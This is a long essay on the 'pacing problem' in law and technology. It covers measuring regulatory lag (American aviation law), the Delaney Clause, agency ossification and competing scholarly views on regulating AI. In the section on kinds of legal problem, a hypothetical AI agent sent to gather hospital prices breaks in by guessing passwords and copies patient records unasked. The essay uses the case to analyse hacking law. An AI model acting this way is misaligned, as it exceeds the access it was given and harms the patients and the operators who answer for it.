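# The pacing problem: how far law lags behind technology, and what that means for frontier AI

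## What the pacing problem is and how a lag is measured

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered flight. For most of the next 23 years the United States had no federal law on civil flying. According to *A Historical Perspective*, an official history of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), fatal accidents were routine, and the industry's own leaders asked for federal safety rules because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without them. On 20 May 1926 President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, which provided for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

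Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that law adapts more slowly than the technology it governs, leaving rules outdated or missing. People now make the same claim about artificial intelligence (AI), where developers release new models within months and a statute can take years.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea behind the pacing problem predates the term. The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922), according to *Sociology and Scientism*. In his account, machines, buildings and raw materials usually change first, and the customs and laws adapted to them change later. Until then, the old rules fit the new conditions badly.

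Ogburn's main test was industrial accidents in the United States. An injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and usually lost if, for example, a fellow worker had caused the accident. Workers' compensation laws replaced the lawsuit with fixed payments. Ogburn could date their arrival closely, because most of the industrial states adopted them within a few years of 1915. It was harder to date when the laws were first needed, because nobody had counted accidents in the middle of the nineteenth century. Ogburn looked instead at the growth of railways, coal and iron. He also applied a modern death rate to the industrial workforce of 1870, which gave about 3,500 deaths a year. He judged that the country had needed compensation laws from some point between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

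That figure depends on an opinion about when the laws should have existed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked the concept as subjective. Many social scientists kept using it anyway, partly because it let them take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something. A lag figure for AI is open to the same objection unless it is measured from a dated event.

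The term "pacing problem" spread with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, a collection of essays edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In his own essay there, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) claimed that technology is speeding up while lawmaking, if anything, is slowing down. A single long lag, such as the one in aviation, supports only the weaker claim that law lags behind technology. To show that the gap is growing, one has to compare lags across decades. Not everyone who thinks the gap is growing considers it a problem. The writer Larry Downes, quoted on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, held in 2009 that technology changes exponentially and law only incrementally, and he was generally pleased about it.

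### The Collingridge dilemma

Discussions of the pacing problem often include a second idea, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the harm exists or will come, and they must be able to change the technology, but they can rarely do both at once. Early on, they can still control the technology but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

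Croy sets this out as a formal argument. A technology is either at an early stage, when control is impossible because nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when control is not feasible because change is expensive, difficult and slow. So control always fails. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today anyone can see the harm, but the car is hard to alter because so many other technologies depend on it.

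Croy objected that most technologies fall somewhere between these two stages. Forecasters in 1990 could predict far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone could have predicted about cars in 1908. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people can reverse quickly and cheaply. Croy doubted that this helps without some ability to predict, since reversibility costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the work behind it.

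The dilemma is about knowledge and control, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, also puts it, whereas the pacing problem is about speed. The Technology Liberation Front essay conflates the two when it calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on social causes. If Congress had been able to pass a law overnight in 1903, it would have had no pacing problem, but it still would not have known what rules an aeroplane needed. In the early 1920s its position was nearly the reverse, because there was wide agreement that flying needed federal rules but still no statute. The remedies for the two problems can also conflict, because a government that acts sooner usually acts on less information. Several formal models examine whether acting earlier is worthwhile anyway.

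### Kinds of law, and frontier AI

Different kinds of law change at different speeds. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An agency regulation is a binding rule that a government body writes under powers from a statute. In the *1926 Air Commerce Act*, the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to provide for matters such as aircraft registration "by regulation". The *Air Commerce Regulations* of the U.S. Department of Commerce (1927) took effect on 31 December 1926. Amendments to them took effect less than twelve weeks later, on 22 March 1927, and Congress could hardly have amended a statute that fast.

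Courts also make law. A judge applies existing rules to a new dispute, and in countries such as the United States and Britain the decision guides later cases. This can begin with the first lawsuit, without a new bill, so a technology with no statute of its own may still fall under older law, such as the law of negligence. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and standards that set expectations but are not directly enforceable. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which companies can choose to follow. Soft law often appears years before a statute, so the lag before a voluntary code is not comparable to the lag before a binding duty.

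Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions in many fields, and companies build the same model into many products. A model is no longer at the frontier once better models overtake it, so a law written for frontier AI has to define it by some test, and the set of models that pass a fixed test changes every year.

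### How to measure a lag

A regulatory lag is the time from a stated starting event to a stated legal milestone. The usual candidates for the starting event are:

- feasibility, when someone first shows that the technology works
- public release, when outsiders can buy or use it
- mass use
- recognised harm

A lag can be measured from when a technology becomes feasible, is released, reaches mass use or causes recognised harm. It can end when a law is formally proposed, is adopted, starts to apply (the date when its duties bind people) or is first enforced. One technology and one law therefore have sixteen possible lags, all of them correct. Feasibility and release usually have dates, but mass use and recognised harm build up gradually, so anyone who measures from them has to choose a threshold, such as a share of households or the first official inquiry, and state it.

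Where the clock stops at application, the lag has three parts:

regulatory lag = recognition time + drafting time + phase-in time

Recognition time runs from the starting event to the first formal legal proposal, drafting time from the proposal to adoption, and phase-in time from adoption to the date when the duties apply. The choice of starting event changes only the recognition time, so drafting times are safer to compare across technologies. Phase-in time is usually a deliberate delay that legislators grant so that companies can prepare, and they may set different dates for different duties, as the EU did in its AI Act.

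Regulatory delay is the reverse of a lag. It is the time a finished technology waits for legal permission, as when a drug company has a working medicine but no approval. A rule that requires permission before release can replace the lag with a delay for later products, so shortening one may lengthen the other. Lag is the usual concern with software because most software needs no permit before release.

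A lag can be measured in full only once a law has passed, and this biases every collection of lags. If a researcher leaves out the technologies that still have no law, lawmaking looks faster than it is.

### American aviation, measured several ways

The familiar figure of 23 years comes from subtracting 1903 from 1926, but the exact lag from the first flight to the signing of the Air Commerce Act is 22 years and five months. The lag is much shorter if it is measured from the start of paid passenger service. The St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line in Florida, commonly recognised as the world's first regularly scheduled airline (Provenzo, 1979, *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line*), began flying on 1 January 1914 and lasted three months. According to the FAA's chronology, the first scheduled passenger service that ran all year and wholly over the US mainland began on 1 March 1925, between Los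 Angeles and San Diego. The table gives the lag from each of these events, to the nearest month.

| Starting event | To the first formal proposal (26 February 1919) | To adoption of the Act (20 May 1926) | To application of the rules (31 December 1926) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight (17 December 1903) | 15 years 2 months | 22 years 5 months | 23 years |
| First scheduled passenger service (1 January 1914) | 5 years 2 months | 12 years 5 months | 13 years |
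| First year-round mainland passenger service (1 March 1925) | proposal came 6 years earlier | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 10 months |

Depending on the starting date, the same statute was 22 years late, 12 years late, or hardly late at all. The 22-year figure is hard to defend as a measure of neglect, because the industry barely existed for its first decade. In 1914 the Census Bureau listed 16 aircraft manufacturers, which together built 49 planes, according to NASA's (2024) history of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's advisory body on flight. The shortest figure is no better, because it starts six years after the president asked Congress for a law. A more sensible start might be the end of the First World War in November 1918, when about 300 plants were making aircraft and surplus military planes were about to reach the open market. That would make the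 lag seven and a half years.

Nearly all of those seven and a half years were drafting time. On 26 February 1919 President Woodrow Wilson forwarded to Congress a proposal to let the Secretary of Commerce license and regulate interstate civilian flying, but it got lost in the last week of the session. (Counting instead from the bills that Congressmen Julius Kahn and F.C. Hicks introduced in May 1920 would move more than a year from drafting time to recognition time.) A bill passed the Senate on 14 February 1922 and died in a House committee. NASA's account attributes little of this delay to the technology. Disagreement about how far to regulate flying was minor and negotiable. Apart from some indifference in Congress, the law was held up by a fight over how to organise the government's own aviation, between advocates of a separate air service and the army, the navy, the Post Office and the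 NACA. Either side could block the other's bill. The questions under debate in 1918 were the same when the Act passed, so the seven years of drafting are poor evidence that aircraft were changing too fast for legislators to follow.

The phase-in was short. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes MacCracken as the Act's primary architect. He took charge of the new Aeronautics Branch and issued its first regulations a little over seven months after the Act was signed. Pilots and owners who applied for licences on time could continue as before until 1 July 1927 while awaiting a decision, so their phase-in lasted thirteen months.

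The end point also depends on what counts as the first federal regulation of flying. A joint Army and Navy board licensed civilian fliers under a wartime proclamation of 28 February 1918, and continued until 31 July 1919. If that licensing counts, the lag from the Wrights' flight is 14 years, and the United States then went almost seven years without such controls.

### Seeing, responding and helping

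The dates of bills and statutes don't show how long a government takes to notice a change, or whether anyone is better off once it has acted. To cover both, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the lag in governing robots that run on AI into three parts. Observational lag is the time until the spread of the robots and their effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of support for the people affected. For Liu, a new enforceable duty or a formal regulatory review ends a lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not.

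In a warehouse, for instance, robots may take over the carrying while workers go on picking and packing. Job titles stay the same, so the change doesn't appear in employment statistics. The three-part formula above would count the months or years before officials find out as recognition time, along with any time they knew and did nothing. Liu's division counts these two periods separately. It also requires measuring coverage as well as speed, since a labour ministry may respond within weeks to every case it hears of but hear of very few. A formal review is enough to end institutional lag, so it can end well before a law is adopted and will often look shorter than a regulatory lag for the same technology. Liu proposes indicators for all three lags, such as how often companies report and what share of deployments the reports cover, but does not yet give a duration for any of them.

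## Why legal scholars say law falls behind technology

Marchant's 2011 essay on the growing gap between technology and law contains a full argument for the pacing problem. Marchant does not number the steps, but they run as follows:

1. Technology is changing at an accelerating rate.
2. Lawmakers write most legal frameworks as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to adjust.
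3. The gap between the two therefore widens. Outdated rules govern some technologies, and no rules govern others.
4. Nobody can realistically slow technology down, least of all technology with economic, psychological or military value.
5. Governments therefore have to make law more adaptive, even if that means going beyond traditional regulation.

Most of Marchant's essay is about the speed of technology and the slowness of law. He gives the least support to his claim that slowing technology is unrealistic, offering only a single sentence that appeals to history. The claim is plausible for technology as a whole but doubtful for particular technologies. Drug approval already delays new drugs, and among his remedies Marchant mentions a proposal by the President's Council on Bioethics for a four-year moratorium on therapeutic cloning.

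### The evidence for acceleration

Marchant's evidence for acceleration is mainly growth curves. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected that the number of transistors on a chip would double every 12 months, and in the 1970s he changed this to every 18 to 24 months. The cost of sequencing DNA fell 100,000-fold in about a decade. The number of internet hosts (computers connected to the network) rose from 213 in 1981 to about 542 million in 2008, which works out to a doubling every 15 months.

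These rates are very fast, but a quantity that keeps doubling every 15 months grows by the same percentage each year, even as the yearly additions get bigger. Moore's revision was, if anything, a slowdown. Marchant also cites an estimate that the number of "important discoveries" has doubled every 20 years for the last 250 years. If that is right, lawmakers in 1850 faced exponential growth too. Some of the figures do show a rising rate. The computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every two years over the long run, but every year in the most recent 30 years. Patent filings grew by about 2% a year between 1883 and 1959 and by 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, though the number of filings also depends on how many companies think a patent is worth having and how many countries they file in.

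A bigger difficulty is that none of these quantities measures the number of legal problems. A chip with twice as many transistors usually raises the same questions of contract, patents and product liability as the chip before it. Discoveries that doubled every 20 years for 250 years would have multiplied almost 6,000-fold, and it is hard to believe that the legal work caused by technology has grown as much. It matters more to a lawmaker when falling costs make some new conduct possible. DNA sequencing raised few questions of consumer protection while only large research projects could afford it, and many more once companies could sell genetic tests to the public. Counting such new questions decade by decade would be a better test of acceleration, but Marchant does not do this.

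### Legislatures and the Delaney Clause

A legislature can deal with only a small share of the possible issues in any session. Marchant borrows the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that an issue reaches the top of the agenda during an infrequent "window", when several factors coincide. It often takes a disaster to open one. Legislators then pass a law and may not come back to it for years or decades. Citing a 2008 article, Marchant notes that every US environmental statute was past the date by which Congress was supposed to reauthorise it. Even when legislators agree that a statute is out of date, they may leave it alone because they cannot agree on how to change it. A similar disagreement held up American aviation law until 1926. These reasons explain why legislatures are slow, but not why they would have become slower.

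Marchant's example of a statute whose scientific basis became outdated is the Delaney Clause. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or in animal tests, however small the risk. Carcinogens then seemed rare enough for regulators to remove from the diet completely. Soon afterwards, by Marchant's account, evidence began to suggest that at least half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at large enough doses, and that most natural foods and nearly all additives contain traces of possible carcinogens.

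The result was especially odd for pesticides. Other provisions let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit a carcinogenic residue on raw crops if the benefits outweighed the risk, so the same pesticide could be legal on tomatoes and illegal in ketchup. In October 1988 the EPA adopted a policy of allowing residues in processed food where the cancer risk was negligible, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A federal appeals court held in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that the clause did not allow this. Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in August 1996. The EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* gives the new standard for residues in raw and processed foods as "a reasonable certainty of no harm". Little disagreement remained by then, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* (1998) lists growers, food processors,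 chemical suppliers and environmental groups among the Act's supporters.

Marchant writes that Congress acted decades after the clause was known to be obsolete, but doesn't say when that became known. Measuring the lag from 1958 gives 38 years, which is too long because the clause fitted the science of its day. The lag is just under eight years if measured from the EPA's attempt to get around the clause.

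The end date is also doubtful, because the 1996 Act dealt only with pesticides. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* described the problem as "partially resolved". The ban still covers other food additives, and a matching provision from 1960 covers colours. In January 2025, after advocacy groups petitioned it to apply the clause, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) revoked its authorisation of the dye Red No. 3 "as a matter of law". Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye. The law firm Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025) points out that the agency had found no risk to human health. Congress amended the food law in 1996 but left the strict rule for additives in place, so slowness alone does not explain why the rule survives.

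### Agencies and the ossification thesis

Agencies can usually change their rules faster than Congress can change a statute, as the early air regulations showed. According to the ossification thesis, US agencies have lost much of this advantage because presidents, courts and Congress have burdened rulemaking with extra procedure. The word "ossification" comes from the law professor Donald Elliott, and the first thorough analysis is McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992).

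Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency only had to publish a notice of the proposed rule, accept written comments, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. A court could strike the rule down if it was "arbitrary and capricious". *Justice Denied* (McGarity, 2013), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, describes the requirements added since. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of any rule with an economic impact above $100 million. A thorough analysis can cost more than a million dollars and take a year or more of staff time. Congress also required separate analyses of, for instance, the effects on small businesses. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews major rules, and presidents have used it to slow down rules they disliked.

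Courts slow rulemaking through "hard look" review, which the Supreme Court summed up in 1983. Judges ask, among other things, whether the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", and they expect it to answer every substantive comment. Companies that oppose a rule can therefore hire lawyers and consultants to attack each detail, and the agency has to answer every objection because a single gap may lead a court to send the whole rule back. Agencies protect themselves by writing explanations that run to hundreds of pages.

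An agency that has been through this has little reason to reopen the rule when the facts change. The EPA is supposed to re-examine its air quality standards every five years, and McGarity found that it rarely finished without a lawsuit to force it. Other agencies go around the process. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has largely given up writing new car safety rules unless a statute requires them, and orders recalls of defective cars instead. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on dangerous substances at work, is McGarity's example of an agency that nearly stopped. In its early years it issued standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene, cotton dust and others. Under President George W. Bush, in McGarity's telling, it issued no health standard of any consequence. (This passes over a 2006 limit on hexavalent chromium, which OSHA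 issued under a court order.)

Yackee and Yackee pointed out in 2012 that scholars had accepted the ossification thesis before anyone had tested it properly, and Marchant acknowledged disputes about how far ossification goes and what causes it. McGarity has since narrowed the claim. He concedes that rulemaking works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones, but says it fails for "high stakes" rules, such as those that start a new regulatory programme or set an expensive precedent. Binding federal rules for frontier AI would probably meet that description. But he mainly blames a long campaign of opposition by business, helped by presidents who wanted less regulation, and neither depends on how fast the technology is moving.

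The obstacles have grown since then. Revesz (2025), who ran the White House review office under President Joe Biden, reviews the past decade in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*. One of his cases shows how hard look review works in practice. The EPA had issued a rule on smog-forming emissions for 23 states, and lower courts suspended it in twelve of them. The other states argued that the EPA had not explained why the rule would still be cost-effective for them. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court sided with them, although Revesz says the agency had given such an explanation.

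The same month, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan had defended the doctrine using AI as an example. She said Congress knows that any AI law will have gaps because it "can hardly see a week into the future" on the subject, The Hill reported. Agencies used to fill such gaps, but judges now have the final word on what the statute means. Some of the scholars Revesz cites expect this to cripple regulation. Others think it is too early to tell, partly because the ruling leaves open how much weight judges will still give to an agency's view.

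### The ozone table

Marchant calls the ozone provisions of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments a textbook example of lawmakers failing to anticipate change. In 1970, Congress told the states to meet national air quality standards by 1975, and largely left the means to them and the EPA. When that failed, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 1987, which many areas also missed. According to testimony recounted in the D.C. Circuit's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the number of areas violating the ozone standard rose from 70 in August 1987 to 90 in February 1989.

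So in 1990 Congress wrote the requirements into the statute itself, as a table. It sorted areas into five classes by the ozone level in their air, from Marginal (0.121 to 0.138 parts per million) to Extreme (0.280 and above). Marginal areas got three years from 15 November 1990 to meet the standard, and Extreme areas got 20 years but faced much stricter controls. The table was based on the standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour.

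In July 1997 the EPA replaced that standard with 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours, because new research had shown that long exposure did more harm than short peaks. The Supreme Court explained in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* why the table no longer fitted. One-hour readings are a poor guide to eight-hour averages. Some areas violated the new standard but had too little ozone for even the lowest class in the table. And because the deadlines ran from 1990, an area classified in 2000 would already have missed many of them.

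The EPA responded by returning to the older, more flexible part of the Act. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could fill the gaps in any reasonable way but could not discard the table. Two years later the new standard was still not in operation, and environmental groups sued. In April 2004 the EPA issued a rule with a converted table, in which an area kept its class if it exceeded the new standard by the same percentage as the old one. But the rule also put 76 of 122 areas under the flexible provisions, and the D.C. Circuit struck down parts of it in December 2006. The standard was twelve years old when the D.C. Circuit (2009) reviewed a follow-up rule.

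The delay was long, but it is not clear that Congress simply forgot that standards change. The Supreme Court reasoned that Congress knew a revision could come at any time, because EPA staff had finished their technical papers for a review of the ozone standard in late 1989. Legislators made the table rigid because two decades of flexible rules had not cleaned the air. This complicates Marchant's conclusion, since rules that are easy to adapt are also easier for an agency to relax. Congress could have avoided much of the trouble by including a sentence in the 1990 Act on how to convert the table, without making anyone act faster. The trouble came from new medical knowledge about an old pollutant, not from a new technology.

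### Courts and the Microsoft case

Courts are slow partly by design. Judges follow precedent, sometimes centuries old, so that people can predict how the law will treat them. They also have to wait until someone sues, and the case can then take years to go through trial and appeal. Marchant cites the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, in which the appeals court observed that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

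The D.C. Circuit counted the six years from the first conduct in dispute, so about half of that time had passed before the complaint. The federal government and a group of states sued on 18 May 1998, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, chiefly by trying to displace the rival browser Netscape Navigator. The trial began that October and took 76 days. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered the company split in two, and the appeals court ruled on 28 June 2001. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit called this timeline "hardly problematic" and thought three years impressive for a case of that size. It compared the case with the one against United Shoe Machinery, decided in 1953, where the trial court alone had needed more than five years. One comparison proves little, but it is some evidence against the idea that courts are slowing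 down.

The choice of remedy troubled the judges. They thought an order to stop a practice achieves little if innovation has made the practice obsolete, "although by no means harmless", and that breaking up a company is risky when the market has changed since the evidence was gathered. They still saw a use for such cases, because a ruling clarifies what the law permits for other companies, and the threat of private damages deters them.

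### Anecdotes and expert opinion

Marchant himself calls the Microsoft and Delaney cases "anecdotal examples". He backs them up with fourteen quotations from experts and commentators on nanotechnology, the life sciences and information technology, who all say the law is falling behind. The quotations show how common the belief is, but they are weaker evidence that it is true, because Marchant picked them to illustrate the point and they are not all independent. Two of the five on the life sciences, from 2001 and 2002, use nearly the same words and list the same examples.

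These explanations don't establish whether the gap is growing. In 1986 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that technological change "is now outpacing the legal structure", and newspapers and law professors were still writing much the same more than 20 years later. Of the three institutions, only agencies are said to have slowed over time on the basis of any evidence, and that evidence comes from the disputed ossification literature. Marchant explains why legislatures and courts are slow but doesn't show that they have become slower.

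Marchant concedes that regulators who act too soon may lock in an inferior technology, and in 2011 he thought it premature to regulate nanotechnology. In the breast-implant litigation that Sheila Jasanoff studied, judges and juries had to rule before the safety data existed. Marchant treats these as exceptions to a general problem, but without a count of cases on either side, it is hard to know whether he is right.

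### Downes, Thierer and the case for lighter rules

Larry Downes argues that technology changes exponentially while law changes incrementally, a contrast he calls the "Law of Disruption". On this account, law falls behind even if lawmaking never slows, because exponential growth eventually overtakes even fast linear growth. Suppose technology and law both start at 1, technology doubles every two years, and law gains one unit a year. After ten years technology stands at 32 and law at 11. After 20 years technology stands at 1,024 and law at 21. But law and technology have no common unit. A single statute on product safety can cover every later generation of a device, in which case a thousandfold improvement may call for no new law.

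Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst writing in The Bridge (2018), names three forces that drive the pacing problem. The technological force is "combinatorial innovation", in which chips, sensors, wireless networks and machine learning all get cheaper at once and inventors combine them into new products. The price of carrying internet data, for example, fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to two cents in 2017. The social force is demand, because people quickly get used to a new service and politicians then find it very hard to take away. This is close to the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, and it has no equivalent in Marchant's argument. The political force is government's declining ability to adapt, as legislators add new programmes without clearing up the old ones.

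Thierer's examples have some of the same problems as Marchant's. He quotes an FDA official who lacked the "bandwidth" to pursue hundreds of rogue stem cell clinics, but faster legislation would not fix a shortage of enforcement staff. He also argues that the market made the Microsoft case moot when Firefox and Chrome began to compete with Internet Explorer. But Microsoft and the Justice Department settled in 2001, before Firefox 1.0 came out in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. Before the settlement, the D.C. Circuit had already thrown out the break-up order, partly because the trial judge had held no evidentiary hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists.

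Marchant and Thierer agree that law lags but draw different lessons from it. Marchant wants governance to keep up, and his suggestions include laws that expire unless legislators renew them, specialised technology courts, independent commissions and compulsory periodic reviews. He admits that reviews have drawbacks. California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles from 1998 and reviewed the programme every two years. The reviews let the state adjust the programme to what was technically feasible, but they also brought repeated delays and a good deal of strategic behaviour.

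Thierer thinks the "pacing problem" is often more like a "pacing benefit", because innovation makes people better off and old rules hold it back. He adds that strict rules tend to drive inventors to countries with looser rules, and he would prefer agencies to rely on soft law. Whether a country is better off without rules for a new technology depends on what the technology does, and Thierer accepts that some technologies could be harmful enough to need oversight.

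## Why other scholars reject the image of a race

Marchant, Downes and Thierer all picture technology and law on the same track, with law behind. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, thinks this picture is misleading. She points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that lawyers have used it for railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet, mostly without asking why it should fit. The picture implies that law and technology have each reached a measurable stage of progress, but nobody has explained what the stages are.

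Most new devices don't require the law to catch up. As Bennett Moses (2003) observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed machine. The latest car has to obey the ordinary rules of the road, and the electric can opener saved time but required no new law. Legal problems usually start when a technology lets people do something they could not do before. For example, IVF made it possible to store embryos outside the body, which meant that divorcing couples could fight over them.

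### Four kinds of legal problem

Bennett Moses sorts the problems that follow into four kinds: a need for special rules, uncertainty, rules that cover too much or too little, and obsolescence. An AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, can illustrate all four. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect hospital prices for a market report. The agent reaches a login page, tries common passwords until one works, and copies patient records along with the price list. Nobody at the company asked for this or knew about it. The obvious American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, whose history *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) covers in detail. The Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization".

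Governments sometimes need a new rule for new conduct. They may want to ban, limit or encourage it, as when they subsidised railways or required health insurers to cover IVF. The 1986 Act punishes break-ins, but lawmakers would have to write new rules to make developers test an agent before releasing it or keep a log of what it did.

In other cases a rule exists but nobody is sure how it applies. Before IVF, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards, a rule giving custody to "the mother" could refer to two women. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee disputed their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded them to the wife, an appeals court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property. In the hospital case, it is unclear how the word "intentionally"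 applies. The company meant to obtain prices, but the agent tried the passwords, so a court would have to decide whether anyone intended the access.

Lawyers often deal with vague words, so Bennett Moses asks what is special about this kind of doubt. She contrasts two philosophers who wrote about the "open texture" of language. H.L.A. Hart's example was the word "vehicle", which certainly covers a car but may not cover roller skates. A careful drafter can settle that with a definition. Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition removes all doubt, because a case nobody imagined can always arise. Even with a tighter definition of "access", legislators in 1986 could hardly have said how the Act applies to software that chooses its own way into a hospital's computer.

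A clear rule can also cover the wrong things. American courts used to accept business records as evidence only if, among other conditions, they were original entries or first permanent copies. Computers update their records and discard the originals, so the rule shut out reliable printouts, and many courts changed it to let them in. If a court decided that nobody intended the hospital intrusion, the law would be clear but the Act would cover too little, because the hospital would have lost the same records as it would to a human intruder. The Act has also covered too much, because some courts used to treat a breach of a computer-use policy as unauthorised access. On that reading, an agent that ignored a website's ban on automated visitors while booking one train ticket could have put its owner in breach of an anti-hacking law.

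Finally, a rule may become obsolete in three ways because one of its premises stops being true. First, the regulated conduct may give way to something else. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 with digital tapes in mind, but people then started copying music over the internet. Second, the reason for the rule may disappear. Third, the rule may become too expensive to enforce. The hacking law is most likely to become obsolete in this third way. The House report on the 1986 Act described its target as "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". Prosecuting such people one at a time makes sense if few people have the skill. If agents let unskilled people attempt thousands of intrusions, hacking will remain a crime, but prosecution may no longer do much to prevent it.

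### Why careful drafting is not enough

A popular remedy is to write "technology-neutral" statutes, which do not depend on any particular technology. According to Bennett Moses, people use the phrase for two aims. One is to treat existing, competing technologies alike. The other, which is much harder, is to write a law that keeps working as technology changes.

Her example is a rule that every new vehicle must have anti-lock brakes. The rule favours one kind of brake, so a better version would require any vehicle to stop within a set distance on a wet road. That would treat all existing brakes equally, but it would disadvantage a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The legislator could instead require that no harmful collision occur under set test conditions, but that would still leave out some imaginable machines. The most general rule, "All must act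 so as to preserve human life", covers every invention, but a car manufacturer could not work out from it what to build.

Some goals work when stated very generally, and Bennett Moses gives the example of rules against the accumulation of market power. For others, drafters can only choose the most general goal that still has a practical effect, and define words that serve as shorthand for something broader. The US rules on civil lawsuits written in the 1930s let each side demand the other's "documents, papers, books, accounts, letters, photographs" and similar objects, but by 1970 the rule needed an amendment to cover computer data. Dickinson notes that even under the US Copyright Act of 1976, which was meant to be technology-neutral, home video recorders and digital streaming caused disputes its drafters had not foreseen.

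Bennett Moses therefore looks for neutrality in the legal system as a whole. A legislature can set a broad goal and leave the details to an agency, judges can read rules in light of their purpose, and law reform bodies can watch for rules that no longer fit. She relied on agencies to settle ambiguities quickly. The end of *Chevron* deference has since weakened that part of her plan in the United States, though Congress can still delegate powers expressly.

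Marchant could accept most of this. A metaphor can be loose and still describe something real, and Bennett Moses herself says this one contains "an important insight", since new technology does cause many legal problems. Her use of Waismann even helps the defenders of the pacing problem, because it implies that new technology produces a kind of legal doubt that no foresight can prevent and that takes time to deal with afterwards. In her 2003 article she suggests a sober meaning for "adaptation": the rate at which lawmakers clarify or amend the law to overcome such problems. Her argument is a stronger objection to the idea of one overall gap between "law" and "technology" that grows wider every year, because four kinds of problem spread over thousands of rules can't be combined into a single distance.

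### Old law for new machines

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators make a similar mistake with AI. The common law, which judges develop case by case, already has general rules on negligence, contract, property and fraud. These rules concern how people treat each other, whatever tools they use, so Dickinson thinks a new technology usually requires only a decision about how the rules apply to it. He wants new statutes to be "rare, modest, and general".

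Elevators are one of Dickinson's historical examples. Courts dealt with early elevator accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, as they would for any other danger. Legislatures then added detailed statutes. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator faster than 200 feet per minute, or a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson finds such laws faintly comic and says they quickly became outdated.

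His best example involving AI is defamation. ChatGPT produced text claiming that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required the defendant to write the words, so the lack of a human author does not make this a new legal problem. The law requires that the defendant publish a false and damaging statement and be at fault, typically through at least negligence. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company had printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". The company could be liable for libel whether a person or a machine had made the mistake. By the same reasoning, an AI company is liable if defective design caused the false statement, or if it learns of the statement and keeps publishing it when it could correct it.

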